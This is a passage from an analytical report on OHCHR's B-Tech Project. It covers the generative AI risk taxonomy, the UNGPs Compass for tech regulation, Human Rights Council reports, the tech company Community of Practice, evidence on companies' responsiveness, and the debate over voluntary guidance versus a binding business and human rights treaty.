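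OHCHR acknowledges that the taxonomy covers harms that people are already suffering or are likely to suffer soon, and mostly leaves aside emerging risks, although OHCHR says these may prove to be among the most serious. This focus is reasonable because real cases are harder for a company to dismiss than forecasts. But the Guiding Principles put the most severe harms first, even unlikely ones, and a list drawn from known cases can't prioritize harms that nobody has yet seen. A company using the 2023 taxonomy today also has to do its own research, because the taxonomy doesn't cover harms that newer models have made possible.

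### From the "UNGPs check" to the Compass

In its main generative AI paper, OHCHR complained that AI governance initiatives tended to leave out the due diligence that the Guiding Principles and the OECD's standards expect of companies. Roehrl found the same weakness in two UN General Assembly resolutions from December 2023 and March 2024, which refer to these standards without endorsing them or adapting them to AI. OHCHR had started work on a tool to address this problem well before the generative AI papers.

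Its working title in 2021 was the "UNGPs check". At a consultation that September, Wendland described it as a roadmap for states to assess whether their policies on technology companies aligned with the Guiding Principles. Geneva Academy's *Engaging Policy Makers on Tech Regulation using the UNGPs* (2021) records that participants tried out the idea on the draft Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. McGowan, then at the Centre for Democracy & Technology, wanted the draft to make clearer that companies must examine their effects on human rights. This would include scrutinising government orders to remove content and resisting those that violate human rights.

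Such a tool might catch this kind of problem. A law can require companies to assess risks and still do little for human rights if the state is the source of the risk and the assessment doesn't cover the state's orders.

OHCHR consulted on the idea again at the UN's business and human rights forum that year. Sustainable Brands, a news site on corporate responsibility, later reported that OHCHR had presented a draft under a new name, the "UNGPs compass". Ebert (2024) worked out the approach in *Fostering Business Respect for Human Rights in AI Governance and Beyond*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper dated 18 April 2024, after expert focus groups in autumn 2023. Ebert wrote it to inform the B-Tech Project, and Wendland and Stadelmann commented on it. OHCHR then published its own guide for policymakers, *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*.

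Ebert's paper came out eighteen months after the Digital Services Act became law. The Compass was therefore too late to inform the Act, on which OHCHR had first tried the idea, but it can still inform amendments and laws in other countries.

### The four stages, applied to a bill

A summary of OHCHR's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* lists four stages for lawmakers: define the problem and the objective, look for gaps in existing law, choose a smart mix of measures, and design oversight and accountability. At every stage, OHCHR wants lawmakers to use evidence and consult affected people, civil society groups and experts.

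Suppose the councillor's case causes an outcry and her government drafts a bill requiring social networks to delete "harmful synthetic content" within 24 hours of a complaint. A company that misses the deadline faces a heavy fine, and its local manager may go to prison. This bill would have the faults that stakeholders described to OHCHR for the 2022 report to the Human Rights Council: vague definitions, excessive penalties that can include liability for individual employees, and short deadlines or automated removal without proper safeguards.

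In the first stage, the drafters would have to define the harm they want to prevent. "Sexual images of an identifiable person, made or shared without consent" is closer to what happened to the councillor than "harmful synthetic content", which could also cover a cartoon video of the prime minister. By talking to people in her position, the drafters might also learn that the deadline for the first deletion matters less to them than stopping the copies.

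In the second stage, the drafters review existing laws, including data protection, cybercrime, company, commercial and labour law, and the rules on online content. They also have to check whether these laws work in practice. If sharing such images is already a crime but the police never investigate, creating another offence will change little, and the money might be better spent on investigators. If the law covers sharing an image but not selling an app that makes one, there is a gap in the law itself.

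In the third stage, the drafters choose the measures, which can include mandatory due diligence, transparency requirements, liability rules, complaint procedures, audits, certification and industry standards. OHCHR advises that the rules should reflect whether a company causes a harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it, and should put the most severe risks first. The bill doesn't follow this advice because it exposes the social network's manager to prison and doesn't mention the app maker. A better version might ban apps whose only purpose is to make such images, require model developers to test for this misuse, and require social networks to run a fast complaint procedure. The drafters could leave the technical method of labelling AI-made images to an industry standard.

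Ana Beduschi, a legal scholar, and Ebert had recommended something similar in a 2021 working paper on AI. According to Roehrl, they argued that the law should make each actor's obligations clear and tailor the mix of measures to the different actors in the value chain. Laws also need to be consistent with each other. If a data protection law required the social network to delete evidence that the new bill required it to keep for the police, the network could not obey both.

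The last stage deals with enforcement. The government would need a regulator that can check what companies do, a way for the councillor to obtain a remedy, and an appeal process for people whose lawful posts are removed. The appeal matters because the original bill gives networks an incentive to delete posts without reviewing them. Suppose a network receives 10,000 complaints a day, a fifth of them about lawful posts, and its staff can review only half within 24 hours. If it deletes the other half unread to avoid the fine, it removes about 1,000 lawful posts every day.

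Existing laws also have gaps of this kind. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems but allows companies to export them outside the EU. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each country decide how far, if at all, its measures apply to other companies. Lawmakers using the Compass should notice both gaps in the second stage, when they compare what the law covers with where the harm occurs. Noticing the gaps won't necessarily lead to closing them, because governments may have left them on purpose to protect exports or to get more countries to sign.

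The Compass also leaves lawmakers to decide what mix is "proportionate". Two governments could follow all four stages and arrive at very different laws, one with compulsory audits and the other with little more than a reporting duty. This may be unavoidable in a guide for countries with different courts and budgets. A more serious weakness is that a government whose real aim is to suppress criticism has no reason to use the Compass honestly. It is then probably more useful to opposition legislators and civil society groups, who can use it to show where a bill departs from the Guiding Principles. OHCHR expected early on that people other than policymakers would use the tool to assess proposals.

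### The reports to the Human Rights Council

OHCHR has also presented the project's interpretation of the Guiding Principles to the Human Rights Council. The Council requested *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022) in resolution 47/23. For the report, OHCHR received 37 submissions from states and others and held a two-day expert consultation in March 2022.

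Much of that report's advice to states concerns powers they already have. They should enforce laws that require technology companies to respect human rights, periodically review whether those laws are adequate, and encourage companies to report on their human rights impacts, or require it where appropriate. OHCHR cites governments that make export credit partly conditional on due diligence, which gives them leverage over surveillance companies that want the credit, without a new surveillance law. Another example is the US State Department's guidance on preventing foreign governments from misusing products with surveillance capabilities.

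OHCHR also calls for cooperation between countries, since one state often can't effectively address a product used in many countries. It records concern about public authorities that hand over services to technology companies without adequate human rights protection. The report's guidance for companies largely follows the foundational papers on due diligence. It adds that OHCHR expects a company to protect one right without harming another and, where it can't, to draw on the human rights field's experience with such conflicts.

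The UN Human Rights Council asked for a second report in resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), which it adopted without a vote on 14 July 2023. It also asked OHCHR to continue its work on the Guiding Principles and technology companies, hold another expert consultation, and this time include activities relating to AI. The resolution stresses that some applications of AI present an "unacceptable risk to human rights" but doesn't specify which, and this probably made it easier to adopt without a vote. The Council also asked the High Commissioner to expand the office's capacity to work on digital technology, but by 2026 OHCHR was cutting staff.

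OHCHR presented the resulting report, A/HRC/59/32, at the Council's session in June and July 2025. University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, a summary of the report, lists recommendations to three audiences:

- **States** should require companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout the life cycle of an AI system, ensure that people can obtain effective remedies, and make their different policies on AI consistent with one another.
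- **Companies** that develop or use AI should carry out that due diligence, set up effective complaint procedures and consult the people affected. They should also monitor whether their measures against gender-related harm work, and report openly on their performance and risks.
- **Investors** should give priority to companies that respect human rights when they develop and use AI.

The report also covers data enrichment workers, who label and check the data for AI systems, often in exploitative conditions. They are easy to overlook when due diligence focuses on how customers use a product, because the harm to them occurs before the product exists. The advice to investors is the least demanding, since a fund can give "priority" to responsible companies and still hold the others.

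The Council received another report on AI and the Guiding Principles at the same session, A/HRC/59/53, which covers procurement and deployment. It is by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, so it is not an OHCHR report, although it draws on B-Tech's work. The Working Group received more than 75 written submissions and focused on AI systems built for a specific task. It refers readers to B-Tech for the responsibilities of companies that develop AI. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would therefore start with the Working Group's report, while the company that built the system would start with OHCHR's.

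In June 2026, OHCHR published a report on states' own due diligence for AI. OHCHR advised states not to deploy systems whose risks they cannot effectively mitigate (CADE, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*).

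## The company community of practice and the evidence of influence

In spring 2021 OHCHR set up the B-Tech Community of Practice, a group for tech company employees who have to persuade colleagues to act on its guidance. According to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021), a few representatives would spend a year discussing the project's recommendations with OHCHR staff and outside experts. The sessions are confidential, but OHCHR publishes summaries of the main themes.

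OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021) lists twelve companies that took part in 2021: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. Ten are American, one is Swedish and one is British. The group included network equipment makers, phone companies and social networks, but it had no member from Africa, Asia or Latin America, and no company that mainly sells surveillance tools.

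### What members agree to do

The group meets online in three formats:

- **Core sessions** deal with particular aspects of due diligence and remedy.
- **Special briefings** cover single issues or new developments in policy and law.
- **Outreach dialogues** bring in other technology companies, users of technology, governments, civil society groups and investors.

OHCHR asks each company to nominate two people, send them to every core session and consider taking a leading role in at least one. It also asks the company to help share what the group learns and to have its chief executive or another relevant executive join a dialogue with the High Commissioner at the end of the year. These commitments require time and attention, but a company could meet all of them without changing a product.

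Two or three outside experts join each core session. They bring experience applying the Guiding Principles in technology and other industries, help OHCHR plan the sessions, and act as "critical friends" to the company staff.

OHCHR turns some of the discussions into briefing notes, blog posts, dilemma scenarios and case studies, but the case studies don't identify the companies. A reader might learn that a cloud provider turned down a government contract after a human rights review. Without the provider's name, the reader can't ask its employees whether the review was the real reason, or find out whether it sold the same service to the same government a year later.

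No membership list from after 2021 is public. Meta (2025), formerly Facebook, wrote in its human rights report for 2024 that it took part in the community that year, so the group continued beyond its first cohort. In its report for 2025, Meta (2026) mentions continued close work with OHCHR, including on the B-Tech Project.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the 2021 list, and no public list shows whether either has joined since. Google, Microsoft and Meta all develop large AI models, so the group has had some AI developers from the start. If OpenAI and Anthropic are still outside it, that is a serious gap, given how much OHCHR expects of foundation model developers in its generative AI papers.

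### What OHCHR reported from the first sessions

OHCHR's 2021 notes describe companies that had human rights staff and some procedures, but were still working out how to use them in ordinary product decisions. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on status of business respect* (2021) reports that the staff who led on human rights had much the same job at each company. They tried to build human rights into company processes, talked to civil society and advised senior managers on difficult cases. Some companies were assessing particular products, transactions and decisions.

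Many companies also had well-rehearsed procedures for responding to new laws or government policies that threatened privacy or free expression. Human rights staff still listed product and service development as a priority, which suggests that procedures in that area were less mature. This difference is understandable, because a risky design choice may look like routine engineering, whereas a government order has a deadline and a legal department to handle it.

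OHCHR chose three themes for the group's further work: the role of boards and executives, risks at each stage of a product's life and each layer of the "tech stack" (from networks and cloud services up to apps), and remedy. The first theme took up three two-hour sessions in April and May 2021. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on strategic aspects of business respect* (2021) covers the first two.

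OHCHR found that all the participating companies had a clear view of their priority risks, and that a growing number of assessments dealt with specific technologies such as AI, 5G and new face recognition tools. It then asked participants which "significant business decisions" called for a human rights assessment. It defined these as decisions, nearly always made by the most senior executives, that set a company's strategic goals or matter a great deal for reaching them. Entering a new country could be one. A company that assesses every new feature might still not assess its decision to launch in a country whose police will demand its users' messages.

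The Guiding Principles require a company's most senior leaders to approve its human rights policy and embed it throughout the business. OHCHR concluded that beyond this, each company has to work out its own arrangements. This is sensible advice for twelve such different companies, but it gives outsiders little to check. The findings also come from conversations with companies about themselves. Knowing the priority risks is only the first step of due diligence.

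On 12 May 2021 the twelve companies met several UN special rapporteurs, independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on a theme or a country. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice hosts dialogue* (2021) reports that a few participants said a rapporteur's letter gets human rights more attention inside the company if it goes to senior management. Letters to social media platforms from the rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery had helped human rights staff and their colleagues understand the seriousness of the black-market trade on their platforms and through their app stores. Other letters took a long time to reach the right person, and OHCHR suggested that informal contact before or alongside the letter would improve the replies.

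So even at companies with a human rights team, the team may need outside help to be heard.

### How the project expects to change companies

OHCHR does not appear to have published a theory of change for B-Tech, meaning an account of the steps by which its work should lead to less harm. The following is a reconstruction from its separate statements:

1. OHCHR clarifies what the Guiding Principles require of technology companies and governments, so that both work from the same norms.
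2. Company staff learn from one another, in private, how to apply the norms.
3. They persuade colleagues and executives to change products, sales practices or policies.
4. Investors and lawmakers make it more costly for a company to ignore the norms.
5. As more companies follow them, a careful company is less likely to lose business to a careless one. Paris Peace Forum's *B-Tech Project* (2021) calls this aim a "rights-respecting level playing field".

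Suppose the human rights lead at a cloud company hears in a core session that a competitor reviews every sale to a police force before signing. She proposes the same rule, but the head of sales objects that a three-week review would lose the company deals. She has a good chance of winning the argument if a large shareholder has just asked about high-risk customers and parliament is debating a due diligence law. Without that outside pressure, she will probably lose, however well she understands the Guiding Principles.

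Comments by company representatives and others at the July 2025 roundtable on technical standards fit this picture. According to OHCHR's summary, they named eight business reasons to support standards that respect human rights, including regulatory compliance, exposure to lawsuits, reputation and a level playing field. These four depend largely on what courts, governments, customers or competitors do. The summary also lists an open question about how to get a company's human rights staff and its technical standards staff to work together. That is the third step, and OHCHR has the least control over it.

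### OHCHR's claims

In July 2024 Scott Campbell, a senior human rights officer at OHCHR, presented a review of the UN's work on digital technology to the Human Rights Council. According to Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024), the review concluded that OHCHR had been "increasingly successful" in getting companies to apply the Guiding Principles when they design services and policies. The Geneva Centre's summary includes no company names or figures. The claim also covers OHCHR as a whole, so it does not show how much B-Tech contributed to the improvement.

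The same review found that companies and states still had no clear way to request detailed advice on a specific problem. This is a notable gap after five years of B-Tech, whose services include interpretive advice given "ad hoc", according to UN Today.

A second claim is that various actors working on the implementation of the EU's AI Act have used the taxonomy of generative AI risks. McGowan said this in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview with the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). The timing makes it plausible. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, only weeks after OHCHR published the taxonomy, so it probably came too late to affect the main text but in time for the guidance and codes that followed. McGowan did not name the actors or say how they used the taxonomy, so "used" could mean that they adopted one of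 its risk categories or only that they listed it in a bibliography.

An assessment that Microsoft commissioned of its cloud and AI business is some evidence that companies adopt the framework. It examined whether the company caused, contributed to or was directly linked to harm, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. But these categories come from the Guiding Principles of 2011, and Microsoft could have used them without B-Tech. Open MIC, which works with shareholders on technology companies' conduct, also judged that the assessment fell short of what the Principles expect. Microsoft published the assessment in June 2023, after first promising it for late 2022.

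### Evidence on the other side

Law professor Yuval Shany is much less impressed with what UN bodies have achieved. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) writes that people expected international human rights institutions to help steer AI policy and find ways to hold technology companies accountable, and that these expectations "remain largely unmet". Shany names B-Tech among the UN initiatives that have taken more interest in AI without producing a detailed and broadly supported human rights roadmap. OHCHR, in almost the same words, describes B-Tech as already providing such a roadmap.

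The disagreement is partly about what counts as a roadmap. B-Tech explains a process that a company should follow whichever right is at stake. Shany wants norms that are more specific than a general right to privacy and less technical than a product regulation. A company could complete every step of due diligence and still not know, for example, when it owes someone an explanation of an automated decision.

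Shany also complains that major AI companies have only very general human rights policies, which don't spell out how particular rights apply to their AI products. The footnote cites Facebook, Google and HPE as examples, all members of the 2021 community. Facebook's policy dates from March 2021, so the group can't be blamed for its original wording, but Shany could still cite it in November 2025. Shany adds that these companies tend not to provide independent complaint procedures. Meta is a partial exception, because its Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether posts stay up, though that covers only a small part of what Meta does.

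The Business and Human Rights Centre has more systematic evidence. When a news report or civil society group alleges that a company has harmed people, the Centre invites the company to respond. From January 2013 to December 2023 it sent more than 700 such requests to over 300 technology companies. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions* gives these response rates:

| Companies asked | Requests answered |
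|---|---|
| All technology companies | 48% |
| Companies with a human rights policy | 62% |
| Companies with transparency reports | 54% |
| Companies with a code of conduct | 44% |
| Companies with none of these three | 36% |
| Members of the UN Global Compact | 65% |
| Members of the Global Network Initiative | 60% |
| Members of neither initiative | 37% |

The overall rate was lower than in clothing, natural resources or food. It fell from 57 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2023, a period that includes B-Tech's first four years. The Centre contacted more companies over this period, which may partly explain the fall, but it still considers the decline a material concern. The rate was 43 per cent for allegations about conflict zones, where the UN expects extra care.

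Five members of the 2021 community are among the ten companies that received the most requests. Meta received 43, Google 19, X (formerly Twitter) 18, Apple 13 and Microsoft 12, together 105 of the 183 requests sent to the top ten. Apple answered none of its 13 requests to respond to public allegations, although it was willing to discuss human rights privately with OHCHR and eleven other companies.

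A later request for company responses had a similar result. In July 2025 the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre and the World Benchmarking Alliance published a report on more than 200 allegations of gender-based harm linked to eleven technology companies, after asking all eleven to respond. Only Foxconn and Samsung did, according to the Centre's *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm*, and neither was in the 2021 community. The companies that did not respond included five members of that community: Alphabet (Google's parent), Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X.

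Response rates are an imperfect measure of conduct, because a company can send an empty reply, or fix a problem and say nothing on its lawyers' advice. The higher rates among members of the two initiatives don't prove that joining makes companies more open, because open companies may be more likely to join. A better test of B-Tech would compare the twelve companies' rates before and after 2021 with those of similar companies outside the group, but the published totals don't allow that comparison. They do show that the sector became less responsive overall while B-Tech was promoting its guidance, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect beyond the group.

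Microsoft's case supports the part of the theory about outside pressure. In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the company had restricted the Israeli military's use of some of its technology, after journalists found that the technology had been used for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A shareholder briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, cites this to support a proposal that Microsoft report on how well its due diligence works. Microsoft had belonged to the community of practice and had already carried out a review, but it imposed the restrictions only after the journalists' investigation. The 59 shareholders behind the proposal held just over $80 million of its shares, or about 0.003 per cent of a company worth more than $3 trillion, so they needed many others to vote with them.

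### Objections to the voluntary approach

Suresh (2024), in *The Case for Mandatory Regulation*, argues that technology companies that police themselves often put profit before rights. This criticism applies especially to voluntary groups, because the companies that do the most harm have the least reason to join, and any member can leave when following the advice becomes expensive.

B-Tech's supporters can reply that the project has never relied on goodwill alone. The Guiding Principles call for both binding and voluntary measures, and OHCHR wrote the investor tool and the Compass so that others could apply pressure. Laws also need people inside companies who can carry them out, much as non-binding rules do. Research ICT Africa reports that, at the July 2026 event in Geneva, participants from Japan's AI governance community said non-binding rules take effect only through developers' everyday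 choices about data, testing, safeguards and oversight.

This reply assumes that governments will do their part. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* disputes that too, arguing that companies enforce their own rules when convenient and governments regulate when it suits them politically. It calls for an independent layer of accountability in the public interest. B-Tech is independent of the companies but has no power to inspect them, so it could not fill that role as it stands.

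The secrecy of the sessions is harder to defend in full. OHCHR says companies need a "safe space" to discuss common problems, which is fair, since an employee who admits that a product contributed to an arrest may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. But other groups are more open. Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that companies in the Global Network Initiative had shown a willingness to accept some external scrutiny of their operations, while urging users to keep asking them hard questions. OHCHR could publish the current members' names, and say which of them sent an executive to the yearly dialogue, without revealing what anyone said.

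Secrecy also strengthens the reputational objection. OHCHR openly offers participants a chance to build goodwill by publicising what they already do, and a voice in discussions about regulation. A company can mention its work with the UN in its annual report, as Meta does, but secrecy prevents readers from finding out what the company contributed or changed. OHCHR would probably answer that reputation is one of the few incentives it can offer, and that a company that has publicly committed to the Guiding Principles is easier to criticise when it breaks them.

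That answer works only if outsiders can compare the company's account with what happened. Meta's "Trusted Partners", civil society groups with a special channel to report harmful posts, reported about 11,800 items in the second quarter of 2022 and 49,200 in the same quarter of 2024. Meta wrote that it had also substantially improved its response times. SMEX, a digital rights group, replied that its own helpdesk and others in West Asia and North Africa had a different experience, and accused Meta of putting "optics over substance". Both accounts could be accurate if the global average improved and the region's did not. SMEX could challenge Meta's claim because it reports posts to Meta, but nobody outside the community of practice is in a similar position to challenge a claim about what happens there.

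### The case for a binding treaty

Some critics want to go beyond national laws. Since 2015 a group of governments set up by the Human Rights Council has been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights. In a typical list of demands published by Social Europe, supporters call for the treaty to cover companies of every size and sector, make states regulate what parent companies do abroad, and let victims go to court in the company's home country.

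For technology, the rules on conduct abroad matter most. The Guiding Principles don't require a state to regulate the foreign activities of companies based on its territory. In *Binding treaty discussions should include technology & human rights perspective*, Smart (2019) calls this a crucial gap. Suppose a social network based in one country spreads incitement in another, and the second country's government is behind it. The victims can't expect help from their own government, and the network's home state has no duty under the Principles to step in. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, human rights advocates argue more generally that holding companies to account only through governments fails when governments don't protect people from companies.

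A treaty could still miss much of the sector. An early draft let states spare small and medium-sized companies some of the burden. Global Partners Digital (2019), a digital rights organisation, pointed out that this might make sense for clothing factories but would be a mistake in technology, where a firm as small as Cambridge Analytica had an enormous effect on privacy and democracy. A treaty also binds only the states that join it. Ten of the twelve companies in the 2021 community are American, so if the United States stayed out, a right to sue in a company's home country would do little for the people they harm.

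The prospects for a binding UN treaty on business and human rights have varied. BSR reported that at the October 2023 round of negotiations, the United States and the European Union participated constructively, the UK acknowledged the value of a binding instrument, and China supported the process. Supporters have since written with more urgency because governments have begun to loosen their rules on business. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026) presents the treaty as an answer to deregulation, and Bernaz (2026), in *Beyond the CSDDD saga*, calls hard law a necessary addition to voluntary standards.

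Bernaz wants a treaty added to existing measures, so it need not compete with B-Tech. But OHCHR's 2024 review found that people lack protection because states and companies don't carry out their existing obligations and responsibilities, and the OECD's participants said much the same in July 2026. On this view, better implementation should come before new norms. A treaty supporter could agree about the cause but conclude that new norms should not wait, because companies have had the Guiding Principles since 2011, and a court that can order them to comply is one way to get the Principles implemented.

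Shany takes a position between the two. The seven principles in the proposed AI bill of human rights would be more specific than anything B-Tech has published, but Shany recommends developing them through non-binding processes for now. With clearer norms, companies would find it harder to plead uncertainty and campaigners could make more specific demands, but enforcement would remain a problem.
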